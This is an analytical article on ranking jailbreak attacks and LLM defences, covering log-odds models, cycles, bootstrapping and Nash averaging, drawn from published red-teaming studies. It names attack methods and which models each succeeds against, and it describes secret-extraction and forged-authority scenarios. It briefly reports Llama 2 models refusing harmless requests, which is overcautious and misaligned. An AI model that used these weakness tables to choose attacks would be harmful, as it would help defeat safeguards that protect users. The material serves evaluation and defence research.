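They apply the method to raw scores, but log-odds are safer for success rates. In the table with rates of 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%, using raw scores gives a predicted success rate of −1.25% for the first cell.

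Head-to-head results are harder to check for a consistent order when some match-ups are missing. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), the source of the mathematics that Balduzzi and colleagues use, separates inconsistencies in loops of three from those in larger loops. If A has faced B, B has faced C, C has faced D and D has faced A, but A has not faced C and B has not faced D, then only the loop of four can show a cycle, because no group of three has a full set of results.

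### Testing a table of results

Testers first fit the additive model, in which the log-odds of an attack succeeding equal attack strength minus defence strength. They can do this with logistic regression, using every recorded success and failure. An attack that never succeeds would get a strength of minus infinity, so the fit needs a mild penalty on extreme values. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which rates models by contests between the things they design, similarly assumes in advance that most ratings lie within 800 points of 1000. If some attacks have far more test cases than others, testers can weight the results. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) does this for a set of games, so that each game counts equally however often the models played it.

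Testers then measure the residuals. For the original table of X and Y, the best fit is:

| | Actual, X | Fitted, X | Actual, Y | Fitted, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play attack | 10% | 22.8% | 40% | 27.2% |
| Encoding attack | 50% | 37.2% | 30% | 42.8% |

Every cell is wrong by 12.8 percentage points. To decide whether chance could explain that, testers can calculate

$$X^2=\sum_{a,d}\frac{n_{ad}\,(\hat p_{ad}-\tilde p_{ad})^2}{\tilde p_{ad}(1-\tilde p_{ad})}$$

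where $\hat p_{ad}$ is the measured rate, $\tilde p_{ad}$ is the fitted rate and $n_{ad}$ is the number of test cases in the cell. With 100 independent test cases per cell, $X^2$ is about 31. If the additive model were true, a two-by-two table would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the model clearly fails. With ten test cases per cell, the same rates would give about 3.1, which isn't enough to reject it. Larger tables have higher thresholds.

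The third step is to count the reversals that are too large to be sampling error. A reversal consists of two differences in opposite directions, and each must be large compared with its standard error. The opening tournament of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, described earlier, contains an example. Against the top-ranked defender, the first-placed attacker led the third-placed one by 25 percentage points. Against the bottom-ranked defender, it trailed by 20 points. If the 200 conversations in each pairing were independent, these differences are 7.7 and 4.4 times their standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain either.

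In a large table, some reversals will pass this test by chance. Ten attacks and ten defences give 45 pairs of each, so there are 2,025 cases in which two defences could change order between two attacks. Suppose that in each case the defences really differ under one attack and are equal under the other. With the usual 95% threshold, the equal defences would appear to differ significantly in the opposite direction 2.5% of the time, which would produce about 50 false reversals. Testers can reduce this number by setting a stricter threshold.

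Next comes the search for cycles. Testers compare every pair of defences under the rule they have chosen and count how many others each defence beats. If $m$ defences have no ties and defence $i$ beats $w_i$ others, the number of three-way cycles is

$$\binom{m}{3}-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\binom{w_i}{2}$$

D1, D2 and D3 each beat one other defence, so the formula gives $1-0=1$ cycle. If a complete set of comparisons without ties has a longer cycle, it also has a three-way cycle, so a result of zero rules out cycles of every length. Testers can check the attacks for cycles in the same way.

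The last step is a bootstrap, which estimates how much the findings depend on the particular test cases. Testers draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate everything. They repeat this many times and record how often each reversal or cycle appears. If every attack and defence faced the same prompts, all the results for a prompt should stay together in each draw. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* uses 500 draws and *SciArena* uses 100.

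Chance can create cycles even if there is really a single order. A bootstrap doesn't show how many to expect, but testers can estimate this by generating artificial results from the fitted additive model, with the same number of test cases as the real table, and counting the cycles in them. If the real table has no more cycles than the artificial ones, it offers no evidence of a true cycle.

### False cycles

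Chance easily produces cycles when defences are close in strength. If three defences are equally good and luck decides each comparison, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles, so on average a quarter of such trios will look non-transitive. Eight equally good defences form 56 trios, so testers should expect about 14 three-way cycles by chance.

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, measured how false cycles disappear as the sample grows. They had eight language models play 31,472 games of Werewolf, a party game in which players with secret roles try to identify or deceive one another. The complete data contain no cycles, and the models beat seven, six, five, four, three, two, one and none of the others. The researchers then drew samples from the games at random and counted the cycles in each sample:

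| Data | Average number of cycles |
|---|---|
| Samples of 1,000 games | 2.048 |
| Samples of 31,472 games | 0.047 |
| Complete data | 0 |

Models with similar ratings probably account for many of these cycles. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had Elo ratings of 124, 122 and 110, with overlapping confidence intervals. A cycle appears whenever the lowest-rated of the three happens to beat the highest in a sample and the other two results stay the same. A tester with only 1,000 games could easily have reported a cycle that would have disappeared with more games.

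Models that rank without cycles in one game may rank in a different order in another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in Werewolf and chess but eighth of ten in poker, where GPT-5.2 came first. A tester who looked only at Werewolf would have found a perfect order and missed the reversals in poker.

The judge can also create cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had language models decide which of two answers better followed an instruction. They counted the instructions on which the judge's verdicts on three models' answers were inconsistent, for instance because they formed a cycle. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, this happened on about 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models they compared. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

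Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second, was part of the cause. It affected more than 96% of instructions when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. But GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave cyclic verdicts even when its preferences stayed the same in both answer orders, so position bias wasn't the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

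Most of these cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. Among 20 models, they found no cycles when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders, and only a few when they chose the order at random. But when they ranked the models by win rate against a single opponent, using each of the 20 models in turn as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking.

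Most jailbreak tests avoid cycles caused by the judge because it scores each reply separately. If testers instead ask the judge which of two attacks produced the more harmful reply, they should run each comparison with the replies in both orders, and have people check any cycle before attributing it to the attacks.

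## Evidence on how often rankings change between attacks

In published results, model rankings often change when testers switch to a different kind of attack, and much less often when testers only make the attacker more capable. Good evidence of cycles is scarce, and the few cycles in the largest table discussed here could easily be due to chance.

### Single messages and conversations

In May 2026 Cisco published tests of 15 closed models, which it had attacked both with single messages and over whole conversations. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The conversations numbered 1,456 in all, or about 97 per model if Cisco divided them evenly. These are the attack success rates for three of the models:

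| | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Nova 2 Lite has the highest rate of the three against single messages and the lowest of all 15 models in conversations. It is 16 percentage points worse than Gemini 3 Pro against single messages and 65 points better in conversations. Both gaps are more than ten times their standard errors, even if each conversation counts as one result, so chance can't explain the reversal.

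Nova 2 Lite also ranks below Anthropic's five Claude models against single messages but above them in conversations. The Claude models had rates of 2% to 4% against single messages and 11% to 16% in conversations. Nova 2 Lite's lead in conversations is only 3 to 8 points, however, and 97 conversations per model may be too few to establish a lead of that size.

Cisco used different prompts for the two tests, so the tests differed in more than the number of turns. Failures in the single-message test were concentrated in a few procedures and subjects, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A model that handled those subjects badly could do poorly in that test and well in the multi-turn test for reasons unrelated to the number of turns.

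Cisco's headline results show reversals between two tests but leave open whether there are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If one model beats another only by doing better in more of the tests, then with two tests it must do better in both. So if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C, which rules out a cycle.

Rankings may change less between attacks carried out over a conversation. Cisco sorted these attacks into five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. For each strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was 80 to 89 points, about as large as the overall gap of 80 points. This suggests that some of the same models were near the top and bottom for every strategy.

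The settings a customer chooses can matter as much as the choice of model. When Cisco turned on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks in conversations fell from 88% to 43%. An attack–defence table would need a separate column for each configuration.

Cisco concludes from the study that companies need protection outside the model. It sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that published safety scores mislead buyers.

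### Thirteen attacks on ten models

A larger set of attacks gives a better idea of how common reversals are. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 13 jailbreak methods against ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and published the success rate for every pairing. The rates come in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 requests per cell. This is part of their table, with each model's highest rate added:

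| | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker (conversation) | 53% | 35.5% | 25% | 73% |
| GPTFuzzer (varied templates) | 9% | 1% | 64% | 15.5% |
| ReNeLLM (disguised task) | 68.5% | 79.5% | 27% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 attacks | 16.8% | 23.2% | 23.6% | 35.1% |
| Highest of all 13 attacks | 68.5% | 79.5% | 64% | 73% |

Claude and Gemini have almost the same average, but GPTFuzzer hardly ever succeeds against Claude and usually succeeds against Gemini, while ReNeLLM does the reverse.

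The ten models form 45 pairs. In 39 of them, each model is safer than the other against some attacks. In the other six pairs, o1-mini dominates five of the older or more vulnerable models, and Claude dominates Qwen3-235B.

Many of these reversals depend on small differences. But in 21 of the 45 pairs, each model is at least 20 points safer than the other against some attack. With 200 requests per cell, 20 points is at least four standard errors, so these larger reversals are very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

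The ranking of attacks changes just as readily, with 69 of the 78 pairs reversing order from one model to another. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues found in 2024, when they introduced HarmBench, that no attack or defence they tested was uniformly effective. This is weaker evidence that rankings change, because an attack can fail against some models and still outperform the other attacks against every model.

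The averages in the table of 13 attacks are still informative despite the reversals. Each success rate can be predicted by adding the attack's average to the model's average and subtracting the overall average of 44%. These predictions account for about 63% of the variation in the table, so much of it comes from some attacks being stronger and some models being safer. But the typical error is 17 points, far more than the 3.5 points or less that sampling error would produce. For ReNeLLM against Qwen2.5-Max, the prediction is 57% and the actual rate is 0%.

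### Cycles in the same table

To look for cycles, we can say that one model beats another if it has the lower attack success rate on more of the 13 attacks. Five models then form a clear order, led by o1-mini, which beats all nine others. It is followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-Max, each of which beats all of the remaining five models.

The remaining five models are GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. They form four three-way cycles, out of 120 possible trios in the whole table. In one, GPT-3.5 beats Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B beats Mistral, and Mistral beats GPT-3.5, each by seven attacks to six.

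The cycles are weak evidence of anything other than chance. All five models average between 56% and 62%, and false cycles tend to appear when scores are close. If each cell is based on 200 requests, changing the outcomes of at most three requests in one cell would be enough to break any of the four cycles. Removing a single attack from the list could have the same effect.

Comparing the 13 attacks across the ten models by the same rule produces no cycles, although 12 of the 78 comparisons end in ties. LLM-Adaptive beats each of the other 12 attacks, even though it never succeeds against three of the models. It ranks only third on average success rate, which is possible because the rule ignores how large each win or loss is.

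The table does show that no single attack and model make a stable pair. Suppose a buyer can choose any of the ten models and an attacker can choose any of the 13 attacks:

1. If the attacker uses GPTFuzzer, the buyer does best with Claude, where it succeeds 1% of the time.
2. The attacker then switches to ReNeLLM, which succeeds 79.5% of the time against Claude.
3. The buyer switches to Qwen2.5-Max, where ReNeLLM never succeeds.
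4. The attacker switches to ActorBreaker, which succeeds 73% of the time.
5. The buyer switches to Gemini, which reduces that to 25%.
6. The attacker returns to GPTFuzzer, which succeeds 64% of the time against Gemini, and the sequence starts again.

ReNeLLM's success rate of exactly zero against Qwen2.5-Max is a little suspicious, because it succeeded at least 27% of the time against every other model. The zero could come from a filter on the hosted service or a fault in the test. Without Qwen2.5-Max, the buyer's best choice against ReNeLLM is Gemini, and the attacker still goes back to GPTFuzzer, but two steps sooner.

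These large swings are better evidence against a single ranking than the four cycles are. They matter most to a buyer whose attackers can find out which model is in use and change their method.

### Five defences on two models

Xu, Hu and colleagues also added five defences, one at a time, to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and repeated the 13 attacks. They report the share of the undefended model's failures that each defence removed. Within one attack on one model, ranking the defences by this share gives the same order as ranking them by attack success rate, because the undefended rate is the same for every defence.

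Five defences form ten pairs on each of two models. In 19 of the 20 pairs, the defence that does better against one attack does worse against another. The exception is on Mistral, where CircuitBreaker does better than SelfReminder against every attack. CircuitBreaker retrains the model, while SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the system message.

There are no cycles if one defence beats another by doing better against more of the attacks. The order is complete on both models, but it isn't the same order:

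| Rank | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden State Guard | Hidden State Guard |
| 2 | LlamaGuard | SelfReminder |
| 3 | CircuitBreaker | CircuitBreaker |
| 4 | Aligner | LlamaGuard |
| 5 | SelfReminder | Aligner |

SelfReminder ranks last on Mistral and second on Llama. Against PAP, an attack that uses persuasion, it removed 1% of Mistral's failures and 94% of Llama's. Xu, Hu and colleagues suggest that a reminder does little for Mistral because its safety training is weaker.

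Hidden State Guard, which looks for hostile prompts in the model's internal activity, comes closest to being the best defence against every attack. On both models, it removed at least 96% of failures under 11 of the 13 attacks. It removed only 20% to 49% under the other two, ActorBreaker's conversations and Multijail's requests in other languages.

Some of these percentages are based on few successful attacks. The BON attack succeeded on only 11% of requests against undefended Llama, so its figures come from about 22 cases.

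A defence that does well against these 13 attacks may still fail against an attack designed for it. CircuitBreaker prevented up to 97% of Mistral's failures here, but the reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded every time against the same kind of defence. Adding that attack might narrow the gaps between the five defences or change their order.

### Stronger and weaker attackers

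The evidence for a single ranking of models comes mainly from studies that vary the attacker's ability but use similar attack methods.

In the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues described earlier, language models that scored higher on an exam-style benchmark were more successful attackers, with an average rank correlation above 0.84 across all targets. Targets that scored higher on the benchmark were also harder to break. With four early Llama models excluded, a curve based only on the target's benchmark score explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate that any attacker reached against it.

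They then predicted individual pairings from the gap in capability, $\delta$, which is the log-odds of the attacker's exam score minus the log-odds of the target's. For a typical target, the predicted success rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.73\,\delta-0.79)}}$$

The strongest attacker scored about 62% on the exam. The formula predicts that it would succeed 68% of the time against a target that scored 40%, 31% against one that scored 62%, and 9% against one that scored 80%. These rates are for the best of four attack methods, with up to 25 tries per request.

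A curve fitted only to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also came close to the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, so the same relationship can hold for models from different developers.

Panfilov and colleagues think the four early Llama models were exceptions because of their safety training. The Llama 2 models are known for refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. A developer can evidently make a model much more resistant to attack than its capability would suggest.

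The ranking of attack methods also changed with the target. PAIR and TAP, which repeatedly revise a request, did better overall than PAP and Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation. But PAP and Crescendo did better against the more robust targets.

OpenAI found a similar pattern in an attacker that improved through training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other, saving copies (checkpoints) along the way. They then tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from earlier and later stages.

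Later attackers were "nearly monotonically better" against all the defender checkpoints, which comes close to a single ranking of the attackers. Testing against all the checkpoints matters because an attacker can appear to improve when it has learned a new method but forgotten an old one, leaving it weaker against defenders it used to beat.

A fairly consistent order is to be expected here because the attackers were successive versions of one model, training on one family of tasks, and OpenAI had designed the process to stop them from specialising. The word "nearly" also allows for some reversals.

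The same paper reports a clearer reversal in which attackers trained alone against a fixed defender did better against that defender but worse against defenders they hadn't trained against. OpenAI gives no figures for this comparison. Training an attacker against one opponent can therefore disrupt the ranking that training against a varied group preserves.

In another experiment, an attacker trained against nine fixed defenders, and the researchers tried each attack that succeeded against one defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed on the others. Attackers could still rank in the same order against every defender, because a good attacker can succeed against all of them by using a different attack on each.

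OpenAI also found that its newer models resisted the finished attacker better than older ones, with success rates below 4% against GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had used that attacker and its predecessors to train the newer models. The result also comes from only one attacker, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 would still rank as the safest against other kinds of attack.

### Different attackers and different tasks

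Jain and colleagues varied both the attacker and the task, so their results show the two effects side by side. These are the success rates over all 21 scenarios, with 105 contests in each cell:

| Attacker | Claude Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

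Against every attacker, Opus defends at least as well as GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 defends at least as well as Gemini, with a few ties. The ranking of attackers changes only once, when Gemini beats Opus at attacking Gemini by 24 successes to 22. That difference is well within chance.

The models rank differently when results are grouped by task instead of by attacker. The researchers repeated three of the scenarios, with each of the three attackers facing each model 20 times. In the smart-home scenario, attacks rarely succeeded against any model. In the secret-password scenario, Opus failed in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. In the scenario where the attacker forged a reviewer's authority, Opus never failed and Gemini failed in 26 of 60.

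Opus was worse than Gemini at protecting the password against all three attackers. Gemini was worse than Opus at resisting forged authority against two of them, and the third, GPT-5.4, never succeeded with that attack against any model. The weaknesses therefore depend much more on the task than on the attacker.

Across the 21 scenarios, Opus did better than GPT-5.4 in six and worse in four. GPT-5.4 did better than Gemini in seven and worse in three, and Opus did better than Gemini in ten and worse in two. Ranking each pair by who did better in more scenarios puts Opus first, GPT-5.4 second and Gemini third, with no cycle. Each defender had only 15 contests per scenario, so many of the wins in individual scenarios could be luck.

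Jain and colleagues also calculated Kendall's W, which would be 1 if every scenario ranked the three defenders identically and 0 if the rankings showed no agreement. They got 0.13, compared with 0.21 in their earlier abstract, which used slightly different success rates. Both values mean little agreement, but the small number of contests would lower W even if there were a true order.

A small change to a defence can remove one of these weaknesses and leave another. The researchers added a paragraph telling the models to trust the main text of a document over later additions that contradict it. In a run of six scenarios with Opus attacking, the forged-authority attack succeeded in 13 of 45 contests before the change and in none after it, while the password attack succeeded 18 times in both cases. Gemini had been the most vulnerable to forged authority, so the change removes part of Opus's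 advantage over it and could alter the overall ranking if a test contained enough forged-authority tasks.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful sequences of messages against the original target and the other two models. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the original target and 12% against the others. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

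If models could be ranked perfectly by their defences, any attack that broke a stronger model would also break a weaker one, but attacks that broke the weaker model would often fail on the stronger one. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini roughly fit this pattern. The low average transfer rate suggests that most successful attacks depend on the particular model they were written for.

### Predicting a model's susceptibility

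If models have a general tendency to give in to attacks, a few test prompts should be enough to estimate how they will do on many others. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this with 79 models and 2,622 prompts in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*.

One of their methods was the Rasch model from educational testing, which is the additive model described earlier with prompts in place of attacks. The researchers fitted it to 50 language models, then used it to predict the overall attack success rate of each of the other 29 from its answers to just five random prompts. The average error was 12.5 percentage points.

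Combining the Rasch prediction with the success rate on the five prompts and a comparison with models that had given similar answers reduced the error to 10.8 points. With 50 prompts, a method that used similar answers and the direct success rate was also good at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models. Even answers to harmless prompts helped predict how a model would respond to harmful ones.

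Helm and colleagues' result is evidence that susceptibility to harmful requests is partly general, so a model that complies on one subject is more likely to comply on others. But they sent every prompt as a single message and compared subjects, not methods of attack. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with Cisco's finding that model rankings change between single messages and conversations.

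Predicting an overall rate is also easier than predicting how models rank under each attack. In the table of 13 attacks, Claude and Gemini both have an overall rate of about 23%, so even a perfect prediction of that rate would not show that they have opposite weaknesses.

### Direct tests for cycles

Searches found no published paper that counts cycles in a language-model attack–defence table and compares the count with the number expected by chance, although one may exist. The counts above for the 13 attacks and five defences are simple calculations from published rates and do not include that comparison.

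The closest work, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023), treats attack and defence as a game. It trains groups of attacking and defending models and looks for a combination of strategies on each side that the other can't exploit. Such a combination is most useful if no single attacker is best against every defender. But using this method isn't evidence that the results contain cycles, because it also runs on results without them.

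The competition organised by Jain and colleagues would be a good place to look for changes in rankings between attacks. It had 22 attacking programs and 21 defending programs, including one basic program on each side from the organisers. All used the same underlying model, so differences in the results would come mainly from the programs. The organisers released the records of 18,422 contests from the final rounds, or about 40 per pairing if they are evenly spread. With so few per pairing, anyone counting cycles would need to compare the total with the number expected by chance.

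## Ranking by Nash equilibrium

When the best defence depends on the attack and the best attack depends on the defence, a buyer and an attacker who keep responding to each other may never settle on a choice, as happened in the table of 13 attacks. The usual solution in game theory is for both sides to choose at random. Balduzzi and colleagues turned this into a rating method called Nash averaging. Instead of counting all attacks equally, it weights each one by the probability that an ideal attacker would use it.

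### The table as a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. An attack–defence table becomes such a game if the attacker picks a row, the developer picks a column, and the success rate in that cell is the attacker's gain and the developer's loss. Either player may also use a mixture, choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

In the first two-by-two table, role-play succeeded 10% of the time against X and 40% against Y, while encoding succeeded 50% and 30% of the time. If the attacker uses role-play with probability $p$, the expected success rates are

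$$\text{against X: }0.1p+0.5(1-p)\qquad\text{against Y: }0.4p+0.3(1-p)$$

The attacker's safest plan is to make these two rates equal, because otherwise the developer could choose the defence with the lower rate. Both are 34% at $p=0.4$. By the same reasoning, a developer who uses X a fifth of the time and Y the rest holds both attacks to 34%. Neither side can gain by changing alone, so these two mixtures are a Nash equilibrium, and 34% is the value of the game.

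For a table with success rates $S_{ad}$, attack probabilities $p_a$ and defence probabilities $q_d$, the value is

$$v=\max_p\min_q\sum_{a,d}p_a\,S_{ad}\,q_d=\min_q\max_p\sum_{a,d}p_a\,S_{ad}\,q_d$$

John von Neumann published a proof in 1928 that the two expressions are equal. A player therefore loses nothing by announcing a mixture first, as long as the opponent can't see which option the random draw picks.

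### Nash averaging step by step

To rate defences by this method, testers:

1. Find the equilibria of the game, which a computer can do with linear programming.
2. If there are several, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly. There is always exactly one.
3. Rate each defence by its expected success rate against the equilibrium mixture of attacks, $\sum_a p^*_a S_{ad}$, where lower is safer.

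They can rate the attacks in the same way, using the equilibrium mixture of defences.

In the cyclic three-by-three table, each side uses each of its three options a third of the time at equilibrium. Every defence then faces an expected attack success rate of $(0.8+0.5+0.2)/3=0.5$, so the game's value is 0.5 and all three defences tie.

Ties are a normal result of this method. If two defences in the developer's mixture had different expected success rates, the developer would stop using the worse one, so every defence in the mixture must have the same rating. X and Y therefore tie at 34%, although X has the better average and Y the better worst-case score. Only a defence the developer would never use can get a worse rating than the others.

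The same thing happens with real results. The table below applies three scores to four of the models that Xu, Hu and colleagues tested, using only the ActorBreaker, GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM attacks. At equilibrium the attacker uses these about 44%, 29% and 26% of the time.

| | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 43.5% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 29.5% |
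| Equilibrium rating | 44.2% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Worst-case score | 68.5% | 79.5% | 64.0% | 73.0% |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen tie on the equilibrium rating, even though their averages differ by up to 9.2 percentage points and their worst-case scores by up to 15.5. A buyer who wants to choose between those three learns nothing from it. (These attacks rank the models very differently, which makes them a good illustration but a poor guide to the models' overall safety.)

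### Copies of an attack

The main advantage of Nash averaging is that testers can't change the ratings by adding a clone, an attack that repeats the results of one already in the table. Here is what happens to the cyclic table if someone adds a copy of A1:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average without the copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average with the copy | 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.5 |
| Equilibrium rating, with or without the copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

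By the new averages, D2 looks like the safest defence and D1 the least safe, although there is no new information about either. In the equilibrium, the attacker still uses A1 or its copy a third of the time. The entropy rule splits that third equally between them, and the equilibrium ratings stay the same.

Near-copies can also distort averages. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three programs average 86, 85 and 84 points on three tasks. Adding a slight variation of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order. Elo ratings have the same weakness. When Balduzzi and colleagues copied one of three players who beat one another in a cycle, the other two moved from equal ratings to 63 points below and 63 points above the middle.

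Lists of jailbreaks often include many versions of one idea, and testers may not notice them or may disagree about what counts as a version. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) gives this as the practical reason to use a method that ignores clones, since testers can then include all their data without first deciding what is redundant.

But adding an exact copy doesn't change the worst-case score or the union rate either. Resistance to clones is therefore a reason to prefer the equilibrium rating to an average, but not to the worst-case score or the union rate.

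The guarantee also depends on the game being zero-sum. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a counterexample based on the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. If the analyst adds a second copy of "go straight", the highest-entropy rule picks a different equilibrium and the ratings change. A developer who also loses customers by refusing harmless requests is not in a zero-sum game, because the attacker doesn't gain from those refusals. The defenders in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge were in a similar position, because they lost points if their models became less useful.

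### Attacks that take all the weight

The main weakness appears if testers add an attack that always succeeds. The ideal attacker uses it every time, so every defence gets the worst possible rating, 100%, even if one is clearly better against every other attack. In an earlier example, two attacks succeeded 5% and 60% of the time against X, and 10% and 90% of the time against Y. With the third attack added, X and Y tie on the equilibrium rating, the worst-case score and the union rate. Only the average success rate still favours X, at 55% compared with 67% for Y.

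The tie is correct for a buyer whose attackers all know the unstoppable attack. It doesn't help a buyer worried about ordinary users who don't know that attack, or a developer who wants to know whether this year's defence improves on last year's.

An attack can receive all the weight even if it often fails. Suppose testers add to the cyclic table an attack, A4, that succeeds 51% of the time against each of the three defences. The other attacks guarantee the attacker only 50%, so the attacker drops them and uses A4 alone. Every defence is now rated 51%, although each still loses 80% of the time to one of the attacks that the rating leaves out.

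This can make ratings jump after a small change in the data. For example, suppose there is a fourth defence, D4, which A1, A2 and A3 each beat 55% of the time and A4 beats 90% of the time. If A4's success rate against the first three defences is 49%, the attacker never uses A4 and D4's rating is 55%. If the rate is 51%, the attacker uses only A4 and D4's rating is 90%. With 100 test cases per cell, a difference of two percentage points is well within sampling error. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump like this. They prove only that a mixture calculated from slightly wrong data is close to unbeatable under the correct data.

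A defence's rating also depends on which other defences are in the table. If the testers remove D3 from the original cyclic table, the attacker's best mixture becomes one third A1 and two thirds A2. The ratings of D1 and D2 rise from 50% to 60%, even though neither has changed. A vendor could therefore get a worse score because a competitor withdrew from the market.

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) make both criticisms in general terms, objecting that Nash averaging may judge contestants on only a few tasks, despite plenty of data on others, and that the result can depend heavily on who takes part. They also object that it requires scores on different tasks to be comparable, but this matters less for an attack–defence table if the testers define success and budget the same way throughout.

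Balduzzi and colleagues themselves call the method a "harsh master" and warn that it takes control away from the user. A tester may have good reasons to care about an attack that has no weight in the equilibrium, for instance because most real attackers use it.

### Who moves last

Even if the equilibrium is stable and accurate, it may describe the wrong contest. It assumes that the attacker doesn't know which defence the developer has picked. A company that deploys a model usually uses the same defence for everyone, and attackers can study it for as long as they like before choosing an attack. In the cyclic table, the success rate depends on who commits first:

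| Who commits first | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The attacker, to one attack | 20% |
| Either side, to its equilibrium mixture | 50% |
| The developer, to one defence | 80% |

The relevant figure for a deployed model is therefore the worst-case score of 0.8, and the equilibrium rating of 0.5 greatly understates the risk.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) distinguish having a suitable defence for each attack from having one defence that withstands all attacks. The 20% and the 80% above reflect this distinction.

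Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, prove a similar ordering for classifiers. Some random mixture of classifiers has a worst-case error no higher than that of the best single classifier. In their example, two classifiers sort points on a line, and an attacker can shift each point a limited distance. The attacker can make either classifier, used alone, misclassify every point. If the developer picks one of the two at random for each point, the attacker has to guess which way to move half of the points, and the error falls to 75%.

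An attacker may also be able to try more than one attack. The union rate is the chance that at least one of them works. Against D1, the three attacks succeed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time. If their successes are independent, the union rate is $1-0.2\times0.5\times0.8=0.92$ for D1, and also 0.92 for D2 and D3.

Testers calculate the worst-case score and the union rate separately for each defence. Both therefore always give a complete order, which may include ties, even when the attacks form a cycle. The worst-case scores for the four models above put Gemini first, followed by o1-mini, Qwen and Claude, although with three of these models the buyer and the attacker could keep switching in response to each other forever. Withdrawing one model from the test wouldn't change the other models' scores.

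But the order applies only to the attacks tested. One new attack that succeeded 90% of the time against Gemini would move it from first to last.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that moves last and keeps trying. A language model generated more than 20,000 attacks against nine defence configurations, adjusting its strategy over hundreds of rounds based on the replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their embedded secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer to reveal all three of its secrets.

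The only defence that leaked nothing was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it and was tested against 15,000 attacks. Checking for a known secret is probably much easier than recognising every kind of harmful answer, so the filter's success may not carry over to jailbreaks.

### Random and changing defences

A developer can recover some of the value of a mixture by deploying one. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, under its assumptions, for any fixed classifier there is a randomised one with a lower worst-case error. The simplest method for a provider with D1, D2 and D3 would be to draw one at random for each message.

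How much this helps depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose that, for any one request, a given attack either always or never works against a given defence, and that results for different pairings are independent. If the attacker knows the table and uses the attacks in the best order, the chances of at least one success are:

| Tries | One fixed defence | A new random defence for each try |
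|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 92% | 92.2% |
| Unlimited | 92% | 99.95% |

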